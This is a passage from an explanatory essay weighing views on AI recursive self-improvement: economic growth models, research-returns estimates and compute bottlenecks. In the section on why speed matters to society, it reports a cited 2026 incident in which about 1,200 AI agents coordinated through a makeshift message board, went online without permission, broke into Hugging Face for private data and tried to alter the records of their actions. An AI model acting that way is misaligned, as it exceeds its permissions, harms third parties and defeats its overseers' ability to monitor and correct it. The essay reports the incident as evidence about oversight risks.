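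Supporters of this view use electricity as their main example. The economic historian Paul David found that electric generators hardly affected productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Many factory owners had replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine, which saved little. The big gains came when they gave the machines their own motors and arranged them in the order of production. They also had to find new ways to organise, hire and train workers, which took years of trial and error across many industries.

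Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI. AI systems learn slowly from practice when mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by driving and collecting data, but this took more than two decades because the early versions weren't safe to test freely on busy roads. Much of the knowledge in a company is also in its employees' heads, where no model can read it. And learning whether a drug or an economic policy works usually requires experiments on people, which societies have good reason to limit.

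The two have kept to this position in 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul that year, Narayanan added measurements of reliability. An AI agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time might succeed at the same tasks every time, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten, which makes it of little use without supervision. Narayanan's team found that standard tests give both kinds of agent the same score. When the team compared models that three leading companies had released over about two years, accuracy had risen steeply, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

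*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), an essay in the pair's newsletter, divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it. Delivery includes testing the code, maintaining it, and taking responsibility for it when it fails. Narayanan estimates in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that each part is about a third of the work. AI has greatly shortened only the writing of code, and the essay argues that better models alone will not shorten the other two parts.

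That last claim is uncertain, because AI is also getting better at planning and testing. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion, asked why AI should not take over more of this work within three to ten years, especially in new companies organised around AI from the start. A factory built for electricity had no shafts and belts to remove, and new companies could likewise spread AI faster than old ones can reform. But a new company still has to satisfy regulators, and its customers will still want someone to hold responsible for mistakes.

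Narayanan and Kapoor treat recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a side issue. In a September 2025 guide to their position, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. From this, Narayanan concluded in his keynote that people will gradually remove the barriers even if the models stop improving, though this may take a couple of decades. He said that today's AI already has the economic potential and that no laboratory milestone will unlock it. This contradicts the argument that AI must first learn to rewrite itself to transform society.

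The pair also doubt that RSI is close. In August 2026, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reported that experts had rejected the papers AI agents wrote on two open-ended research questions. But in a footnote to the 2025 guide, the pair concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if RSI is achieved. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument, because RSI should hardly matter if AI can't remove outside limits by improving itself. The concession makes sense only if a much more capable AI could get round those limits in other ways, for example by doing the tedious work of connecting itself to a hospital's old computer systems. The delays they predict come largely from how quickly people learn and reorganise, so their forecast is least secure where AI could do that work too.

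### Growth from automating ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett also think AI can transform the economy without a self-improvement loop, but they expect a much larger effect, with growth perhaps ten or more times faster than today's. They argue this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), which disputes the popular idea that AI will change the economy mainly by doing research.

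Erdil and Barnett begin with how much research and development (R&D) has contributed to past growth. From 1988 to 2022, labour productivity in the United States grew by about 1.9 percent a year. Private R&D accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of this, and they estimate that public R&D contributed about the same amount, so R&D as a whole accounted for roughly a fifth of the growth. About half of the growth came from giving each worker more capital, such as machines and buildings. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

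Their comparison between research and ordinary work depends on elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input rises by one percent. Labour in the US economy has an elasticity of about 0.6, so 10 percent more workers would raise output by about 6 percent if nothing else changed. They estimate that the elasticity of R&D is about a fifth as large. Even if R&D had caused all the growth in the economy's efficiency, its elasticity would be only about 0.3.

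AI that can do ordinary jobs would in effect add workers, and building more chips and machines could add still more. Their output would pay for further chips and machines, and producers would learn from experience as they expanded. Growth could therefore accelerate without any AI altering itself. Erdil and Barnett do not think today's models could do all this. They expect much better ones, but think the improvement will come mainly from more compute and less from research into AI.

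They also expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research. As an example, they list fourteen tasks that medical scientists do and judge that only six, including just one of the five most important, can be done through abstract reasoning alone. The tasks that require more include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI system that could do all fourteen could probably do most other jobs as well.

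This is persuasive about medical scientists but much less so about AI researchers, who do nearly all their work on computers. AI could therefore automate AI research while most laboratories still needed people at the bench. The historical figures also come from an economy in which R&D spending rose gradually, so they are a weak guide to what would happen if the amount of research rose a thousandfold. For the same reason, the elasticity for labour is an equally weak guide to what would happen if AI supplied a thousand times as many workers.

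### AI services that improve AI technology

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* how AI could help improve AI without any one system rewriting itself. He suggested thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services that each do a particular kind of task, rather than as one all-purpose agent. Services can also do the tasks involved in developing AI. For example, one service might propose architectures, another might train models with them, and a third might test the results. Engineers could then choose which model to release as a replacement for the old one. The new model might write better training code, which would speed up the next round.

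Machine tools improved in a similar way in the nineteenth century. Machinists used lathes to cut the screws for more accurate lathes, which could then cut better screws, without any lathe rebuilding itself.

Drexler was mainly concerned with safety. He thought people could have the benefits of very capable AI without building a single agent that pursued long-term goals of its own. AI has since developed only partly as he described. A general model now does many tasks he might have given to separate services, and companies sell agents that work for hours at a time. But AI companies still develop new models much as he imagined.

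Drexler's proposal does not rule out an intelligence explosion. If services did all the work of developing AI, each improvement could speed up the next, as in a single program that rewrote itself. Ord's broad definition of RSI would cover this case too. Someone can therefore accept Drexler's account and still worry about very rapid progress.

### What would happen if capabilities froze

Anthropic expects major changes even if AI stays at its mid-2026 level. It points to the software flaws that Mythos Preview found and to how much of the economy has yet to adopt today's models. It also thinks a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, because each employee will direct many AI agents.

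Anthropic thinks progress could stall if training larger models on more data doesn't produce good research judgement. Developers would then need a new idea as important as the Transformer, the architecture that all leading models use. Progress could also stall if chip factories or electricity grids grow too slowly. But Anthropic considers a stall unlikely, because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same kind of curve, with no sign yet of levelling off.

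Anthropic thinks a more likely scenario is that AI does much of the work of developing AI while people still choose the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. AI builds its own successors without people only in a further scenario. Anthropic therefore expects great changes in two scenarios where people are still in charge of improving AI.

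The security example is strong evidence, because the flaws were in real software and the model found them without changing its own weights. But software is an unusually favourable field for AI, since a computer can often test quickly whether a flaw is real. The claim that small companies will do the work of large ones is mostly a forecast. At Anthropic, AI now writes code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

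Engineers call this problem Amdahl's law. When one part of a process gets faster, the other parts still take as long as before, which limits how much time is saved overall. Two examples with invented numbers show how severe this limit can be.

### Illustration 1: cheaper tasks

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year, including $20 million on tasks that AI can help with. If AI halves the cost of those tasks, the company's total costs fall by 10 percent, to $90 million, and then stay there unless something else changes.

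If the same thing happened across a whole economy, the same spending would buy about 11 percent more. At the growth rate that Erdil and Barnett cite for American labour productivity, that gain would normally take between five and six years. If companies took ten years to adopt the technology, it would raise annual growth by about one percentage point during that decade and not afterward.

Better AI would not help much if it could still do only the same tasks. Even if it did them for free, costs would fall by only 20 percent. The gain would be larger if AI learned to do other tasks, or if lower prices led people to invent new uses for the tasks that became cheaper, as they did with electricity.

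### Illustration 2: tasks that need each other

Suppose production requires two equally important kinds of task, such as designing buildings and constructing them. More design work is a poor substitute for construction. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily producers can use more of one input in place of another. At zero, they cannot substitute at all. Above 1, they can substitute easily enough that an abundance of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

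Let the elasticity be 0.5. If A is the amount of the first kind of task and B the amount of the second, the standard formula gives

output = 2AB / (A + B).

At the start A and B are both 1, so output is 1. AI then increases A while B stays where it was:

| Amount of the first task (A) | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 2 |

So output only doubles, even if AI can do an unlimited amount of the first task. Similarly, if you travel out and back at the same speed and the outward journey becomes instantaneous, the trip still takes half as long as before, so your average speed only doubles.

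The limit depends heavily on the elasticity. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 0.7 between labour and machinery in American manufacturing. With that value, the same calculation gives a limit of about five times the original output. At 1 or above there is no limit. Nobody knows the elasticity between tasks that AI can do and tasks that it can't, and it probably varies widely between industries.

B may also rise as workers move from the first task to the second. Suppose each kind of task took half the workforce. If everyone who used to do the first task moved to the second and did it equally well, B would double and output would be four times its original level. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to work that AI has not yet automated. Erdil and Barnett expect AI eventually to do nearly all kinds of work, so that no large group of tasks holds back the rest. This disagreement explains much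 of the difference between their forecasts.

Even the lower limit would be a very large change. Output per worker takes about 37 years to double at 1.9 percent a year. If AI doubled it in ten years, most people would call that a transformation, even though it would be a one-time gain.

### One-time gains and accelerating ones

The main objection to this view is that a fixed tool gives a one-time gain, and growth returns to its old rate once every company has adopted it. A tool that improves itself might take over new tasks at a faster rate each year, so its gains could keep getting larger.

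But people usually keep improving their tools. For about half a century, engineers roughly doubled the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years. They used existing computers to design the new chips, but no chip redesigned itself. Similarly, AI would not have to improve itself to repeat the gain in the first illustration. If people improved it enough to cut total costs by 10 percent every year, costs would fall by more than half in seven years and by more than nine tenths in 22.

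Such gains would be steady rather than accelerating, so the objection is still partly persuasive. There are only so many people, and they can work only so fast. If AI did the improving, effort could grow with the amount and quality of AI, which might make progress much faster. But growth could also accelerate without AI rewriting itself. In Erdil and Barnett's loop, it accelerates because extra output is turned into more chips and machines, and in Drexler's, because people get better services for developing AI.

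Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology has, but sees no sign of sudden, runaway improvement. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published the essay, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not there is an explosion in 2027.

Smith may be right about 2040, but the speed still matters to the people living through the change. Narayanan told Persuasion that if AI transforms work over decades, governments can use familiar policies, such as helping people learn new skills and find new jobs. Those policies would be too slow if the change took only a year or two.

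## The view that self-improvement could set off an intelligence explosion

People who think that AI might transform society within a year or two usually expect AI to speed up its own development. Their argument goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

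Good's argument doesn't require a machine to rewrite itself, only to design other machines. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. He also guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which looks like a good guess sixty years later.

### Why better machines need not bring an explosion

Good's first steps are hard to fault, because his definition makes them nearly true. His claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is harder to defend. Ord points out that Good left a step unstated: the process can repeat, with the first machine building a second, the second building a third, and so on.

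Machines could go on designing better machines forever without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent more capable, and each later step adds half as much ability as the one before. Every machine then designs a better one, but none is ever as much as 20 percent better than the first. Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's conclusion for this reason. An explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if a scarce input holds up the process.

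Another weakness of the definition is that it compares the machine with any one person, but thousands of people design AI and share what they learn. A machine could be better than each of them and still make slower progress than all of them together. Running many copies would solve this if there were enough computers, so the size of the explosion depends partly on how many copies the available chips can run, which Good's argument leaves out.

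### What Yudkowsky added

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the idea much more specific in *Creating Friendly AI*, a document on how to make a very powerful AI safe, which he wrote for the Singularity Institute in 2001. His default scenario starts from a single "seed AI", a program designed to improve itself. In a slow takeoff, the program would need months or years to surpass humans. In a hard takeoff, it would go from there to superintelligence in weeks or hours.

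Yudkowsky advised people working on safety to assume a hard takeoff, even if they thought it unlikely. He compared them to the engineer of a toll bridge, who is cautious if he assumes that ten times as many drivers as expected will cross, whereas the bridge's accountant is cautious if she assumes that half as many will pay the toll. This is good safety advice, but it isn't evidence about how fast takeoff will be. Yudkowsky also thought that an extremely fast takeoff was the most likely outcome, and he gave his main reasons seven years later.

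In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky (2008) used bonds to illustrate how feedback affects growth. A bondholder who spends the interest gets the same amount every year, but one who uses it to buy more bonds earns compound interest, so the total grows faster and faster. The equation changes from y = f(t), where the total y depends only on the time t, to dy/dt = f(y), where the speed of growth depends on the total so far. Yudkowsky expected AI to change technological progress in a similar way, because researchers would be producing better researchers.

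He distinguished this from a one-time gain. A compiler is a program that turns a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, and some compilers also make those instructions faster. If such a compiler processes its own code, it may become 50 percent faster, but a second pass brings no further improvement. This example counts against the view that self-rewriting is what turns a tool into something more.

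Yudkowsky's best example concerns engineers at the chipmaker Intel, who use computers to design faster computers. Many people said that this was already recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky proposed testing how much faster chips would improve if the engineers had computers from ten years in the future, but none of the knowledge that went into them. He guessed that computing power would double in about seventeen months instead of eighteen, because slow computers were not what held the engineers back.

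If the engineers are programs running on the chips they design, the first doubling still takes eighteen months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months and the third takes four and a half. The total never exceeds thirty-six months, however many doublings there are. Yudkowsky did not believe that this would happen, and he thought the example left out the most important possibility, which was smarter researchers instead of faster ones. Still, the Intel test is a good one, and it can be applied to AI companies today by estimating how much sooner a company would finish the model after next year's if it had next year's model now.

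Yudkowsky was less convincing when he claimed that self-improvement would almost certainly either die out or explode. He compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more on average but grows without limit if each leads to 1.0006. Steady, moderate growth, he argued, would require an unlikely coincidence.

The arithmetic is right, but such a small difference takes many rounds to show. If both reactions start with 1,000 neutrons, they differ by little more than 1 percent after ten rounds. After ten thousand, two or three neutrons are left in the first case and there are about 400,000 in the second. A reactor gets through that many rounds very quickly, but an AI company needs months to produce a new model, so AI could be just above the threshold for years and look much like any other improving technology.

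Yudkowsky also argued from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and evolution did not slow down as it approached human intelligence. He inferred that better designs for minds had not become harder to find, at least up to the human level. He conceded that intelligent designers might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not, and later developments give this possibility some support. Yudkowsky suspected that a desktop computer could run a mind of roughly human ability, but AI reached its present level largely through enormous increases in compute.

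The economist Robin Hanson, who debated this with Yudkowsky at the time, compared minds to cities. Cities improve bit by bit. Their parts depend on each other in ways that no planner fully understands, so nobody can replace a city with a vastly better one built from a new theory. Hanson expected the same of minds. He also pointed out that many parts of an economy help each other grow without making growth accelerate. So far, AI has developed more as Hanson expected. Several companies have improved their models step by step, and no single program has suddenly become far more capable than the rest.

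### A research workforce that builds a better one

More recent versions of the argument don't require a seed AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) starts from the research staff of an AI company. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that are trying to automate AI research, so they know the work first-hand but also have an interest in people believing it will succeed.

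As AI gets better and faster at research, it effectively gives a company more researchers. This larger workforce then builds better AI, which enlarges the workforce again.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could be. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ. Because the figure for a day's work could be ten times too high or too low, they give a range from 2 million to 200 million.

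The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. It also assumes that OpenAI would use all its computing capacity for research, leaving none for its customers. But if expert AI cost ten times as much to run and OpenAI used only a tenth of its chips for research, the middle estimate would still be 200,000 researchers.

The argument focuses on software because developers can put a gain in software to use immediately. If a company finds a way to run its AI models with half the compute, it can install the new code on the chips it already has and run twice as many AI researchers to look for the next improvement. A better chip design doesn't help until manufacturers have made the chips and builders have put up a data center to house them, which usually takes years. Feedback through hardware may be just as powerful in the end, but it is much slower.

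Chan and colleagues accept that older technologies had such feedback loops too, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. But AI may do a larger share of the work. A faster chip speeds up only some of an engineer's tasks. If AI did all the research, better software would speed up all of it. At the present rate of improvement in efficiency, the automated workforce would then grow a hundredfold within months or years, compared with the seven decades it took the number of researchers in the United States to grow by as much.

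Several things could slow AI self-improvement. Ideas get harder to find, some tasks may be hard to automate, and experiments need compute, data and time. The first problem has been observed the longest. In fields from farming to drug development, countries have needed more and more researchers just to keep progress at the same rate. An intelligence explosion therefore requires the AI workforce to grow faster than the problems get harder.

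### The growth equation

Economists already had an equation for this contest. Charles Jones published it in 1995, when he was trying to explain why economic growth had not accelerated even though rich countries employed many more researchers than before. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it can do with a given amount of compute, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

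dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency rises, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast. The gain is usually smaller, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other. If λ is 0.75, doubling their number makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

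The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, the same team could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that annual percentage gain falls by about 29 percent each time efficiency doubles.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays the same, the only term that changes on the right side of the equation is A^(−β), which shrinks as A rises. Progress therefore slows unless the number of researchers keeps growing.

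Now let AI do all the research. The amount of AI labour is the compute C multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it, so L = C·A. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

Since C stays fixed, the growth rate now depends only on A and on the difference between λ and β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger, because every gain in efficiency adds more to the research effort than to the difficulty, and slows down if β is larger.

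Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call it the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research input so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, continues at the same percentage rate if r is 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β on A in the equation for dA/dt. His r passes 1 when the ratio does, but otherwise the two numbers differ.

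### What the equation gives for two sets of numbers

If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.75, r is 1.5 (Ord's r would be 1.25), and each tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 10^0.25, or about 1.8. If λ is 0.4 with the same β, r is 0.8 (Ord's r would be 0.9), and each tenfold gain multiplies the growth rate by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.8.

| Efficiency, compared with the start | Growth rate if λ = 0.75 | Growth rate if λ = 0.4 |
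|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 3.16 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 5.62 | 0.50 |

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year in both cases. With the higher λ, the second doubling takes about ten months and the tenth about two and a half months, so efficiency rises a thousandfold in a little over five years. With the lower λ, the tenth doubling takes nearly two years, and the same gain takes about fourteen years.

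A thousandfold gain in fourteen years, with no new chips, would be extraordinary progress. It is therefore misleading to say, as people often do, that the process fizzles out when r is below 1.

The comparison also leaves out the jump in research speed when AI takes over the work. Suppose the new AI workforce is equivalent to a thousand times the human one. Even with λ at 0.4, research immediately becomes about sixteen times faster. Progress then slows with each further gain, but efficiency would have to rise a trillionfold before the pace fell back to its earlier level. That figure is unrealistic, because software would reach physical limits and experiments would run short of compute long before then. The value of r determines only whether progress keeps speeding up after full automation, and the size of the first jump may matter more to the people living through it.

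### Estimates of the returns to research

Ho and Whitfill, two researchers at Epoch AI, produced the estimates that Chan and colleagues rely on. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), they estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Their central values ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The research organisation Forethought had also concluded from historical evidence, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns.

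To get these numbers, Ho and Whitfill measured how much research people had done by counting papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work. They measured how much the software had improved using estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given result had fallen. For example, if models in 2025 need a third of the compute that equally good models needed in 2024, efficiency has tripled. Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume progress had been steady.

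The estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the 90 percent interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above the threshold of 1. The intervals for the other two fields include values below 1, in one field as low as 0.38.

Chan and colleagues use the averages for the three fields, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, to calculate how quickly progress might speed up. The two averages differ by 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76 percent as long. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about eight and a half doublings. They start from recent estimates suggesting that training efficiency now doubles about every four and a half months. The doublings then take 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, and the first nine add up to about seventeen months.

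So if AI took over all of this research and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast about a year and a half later. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

One input, a λ of 1.40, looks wrong, though. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by more than 2.6, as if they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to determine λ and β separately, and hope that their ratio is more reliable.

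But "about 1.5 years" is best read as an example of what the equation can produce, because it depends on the difference between λ and β, which can vary widely even when their ratio, r, stays the same. With r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and nearly four years if λ is 0.5. The acceleration could also be much quicker, because the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any jump when millions of AI researchers replace thousands of human ones.

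The estimate of r could also be wrong in either direction. The Transformer's designers took one of its components, residual connections, from computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses some of the work that improved language models. Ho and Whitfill think a wider count, including universities, would probably show research effort growing more slowly than their figures do. The same progress would then have come from less growth in effort, and r would be higher. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates ignore improvements made after the main training, such as better scaffolds, which also suggests a higher r.

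However, companies were also buying far more compute in the same years. Some software improvements, such as the Transformer, work well only at large scale. Part of the apparent software progress may therefore have come from more chips, in which case r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that does not depend on counting papers. They combined the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022 into a single measure of research input, giving compute about two thirds of the weight. Compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and staff at about 0.85, for a combined rate of roughly 1.15. Software efficiency, the output, grew at about 1.1. Dividing output by input gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method also has a flaw, because it leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outsiders, but it shows that a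 reasonable change of method can easily move r across the threshold.

All these figures are based on the assumption that AI labour grows without needing more compute for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that one simple correction for this would cut their estimates by two thirds and put all of them below 1.

The equation was also made for whole economies, where the number of researchers and the level of productivity rise by a few percent a year. Applying it to a workforce that might grow a hundredfold in a year extends it far beyond anything economists have observed. The estimates give good reason not to rule out an explosion, but they are much too weak to show that full automation would lead to one.

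### More researchers or better ones

Good and Yudkowsky were writing about machines that become more intelligent, but the A in the equation measures efficiency. With a higher A, the same chips can run more AI researchers of the same quality. Ord therefore thinks the equation describes an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence.

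Running more copies of a weak model may not make up for its lack of ability. Ho and Whitfill write that even infinite copies of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Yudkowsky had earlier made the same point about animals, noting that a human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees cannot do the work of one human.

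Ord treats the equation as something like a lower bound. AI researchers could always work on efficiency, or on making AI smarter whenever that was a better use of their time. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, gains in intelligence would speed up research by more than the equation allows.

That is plausible, but intelligence may have risen much more slowly than efficiency for the same research effort, in which case the returns would be lower than the estimates suggest. The existing estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can use a trained one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how closely the returns to these two kinds of efficiency match.

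### Why the speed would matter to society

Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring forward medical cures and new kinds of manufacturing by years or decades. They also write that progress at the current pace would eventually help deliver those benefits, so on their view self-improvement would mainly change how soon the transformation comes and how much time people have to prepare.

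In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine a century of progress in a decade. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945. At ten times the speed, those events would be eight months apart. Governments took another 23 years to agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. If AI made physicists ten times faster but not diplomats, weapons would advance by more than two centuries of development at the old pace before the treaty was ready.

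How dangerous this is depends on whether protection can speed up as much as the threat. In computer security it might, because AI can look for flaws and also write the fixes. This is harder in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine.

People could also lose track of what AI is doing. If AI does most of the research, fewer people will understand the work well enough to notice when something has gone wrong, and a model with bad aims could pass them on to its successors. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents inside OpenAI were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Instead, they set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private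 information. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. The incident is evidence that oversight can already fail. Because it happened without an intelligence explosion, it is only indirect evidence of how much worse faster progress would make the problem.

The last worry is about power. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain a powerful group only while it cannot outthink and outmanoeuvre them all. Chan and colleagues fear that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might attack first to prevent this. A government that had automated its main functions would also need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

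Much depends on how quickly others catch up with the leader. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that models whose weights anyone can download are about four months behind the best private ones. That gap is small today, but if progress became ten times as fast and the delay stayed the same, it would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. The delay might shrink, since competitors would have AI researchers too, and stolen or published methods would help them. But a company or government that is ahead could also keep its best model to itself, and outsiders might not learn for some time that they had fallen behind.

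## The view that self-improvement will run into limits

Many people accept that AI helps to build better AI but expect the process to slow down well before it becomes an explosion. AI research needs computing power, data, time and good judgement, and a better model does not automatically provide more of them. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Matthew Barnett on the "data and compute bottlenecks" in the way. Barnett and Ege Erdil expect ordinary work to matter more than research.

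### Whether researchers can make up for scarce compute

AI companies test most ideas by training models with them and comparing the results. Suppose a company had a hundred times as many researchers, all of them AI, but no more chips for experiments than before. The researchers might plan experiments so carefully, or learn so much from small ones, that research sped up enormously. Economists would then call labour and compute substitutes. But if every promising idea still needed a large test run, most of the new researchers would spend their time waiting for chips. Labour and compute would then be complements, like drivers and lorries in a haulage firm, which can't deliver more by hiring more drivers than it has lorries.

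The elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is above 1 if they are substitutes and below 1 if they are complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if it is above 1, fully automated software research explodes whenever the returns to research are high enough, as in the growth equation. If it is below 1, the shortage of compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

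They estimated the elasticity from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily use compute in place of labour should respond by buying far more compute per employee, and these companies did. The estimate was 2.58, which indicates that labour and compute are strong substitutes. A 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6 percent more compute per employee.

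But leading models also grew enormously over the decade, and a test on a tiny model may not show whether an idea works on a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, counting experiments near the size of the company's leading models instead of units of compute. The elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing unless the company also runs more large experiments.

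The same facts can give opposite answers about whether compute substitutes for researchers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper but leading models need a hundred times as much of it, so a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Suppose also that an AI company shifts part of its budget from salaries to compute. If compute is measured in units, the company has moved its spending toward something that became cheaper, as firms do with substitutes. But it is also spending more on full-size experiments, which became more expensive, presumably because its researchers could not manage without them.

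Neither estimate is strong, since both rest on only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs, which would make research compute nine times training compute rather than a third of it. A different ratio would not matter if it had stayed the same all decade, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

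The two estimates still differed sharply in most of the checks that Whitfill and Wu ran. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, they got 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89. They describe this as a similar result, although a value below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes.

The first estimate uses better data, but the second probably measures the right thing. Taking the size of the leading models into account changed the answer greatly, when it should have made little difference if raw compute were what mattered. More efficient software does not solve the problem by itself, because a company also uses the efficiency to make its leading models more powerful, and its experiments have to keep up. Getting steadily better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones would help. AI researchers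 might well be good at this, though nobody has shown that they are.

The most convincing way to test whether labour and compute are complements would be for AI companies to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make this experiment cheaper. An even cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress if they doubled their researchers, their compute, or both. Labour and compute are complements if doubling researchers alone would hardly help but doubling both would.

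Some improvements may also pay off only when models get bigger. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that the efficiency of the main stage of training rose about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. An AI system that had to improve itself on a fixed set of chips might therefore soon run out of useful ideas. On the other hand, researchers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because their employers kept paying for such runs. If chips became scarce, people or AI could look for methods that suit smaller runs.

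The supply of chips is not fixed either. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in money to buy more chips. This feedback loop is slower than one in software, and spending on chips cannot grow faster than the economy forever. Local opposition can also slow the loop. It led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

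### How long each round takes

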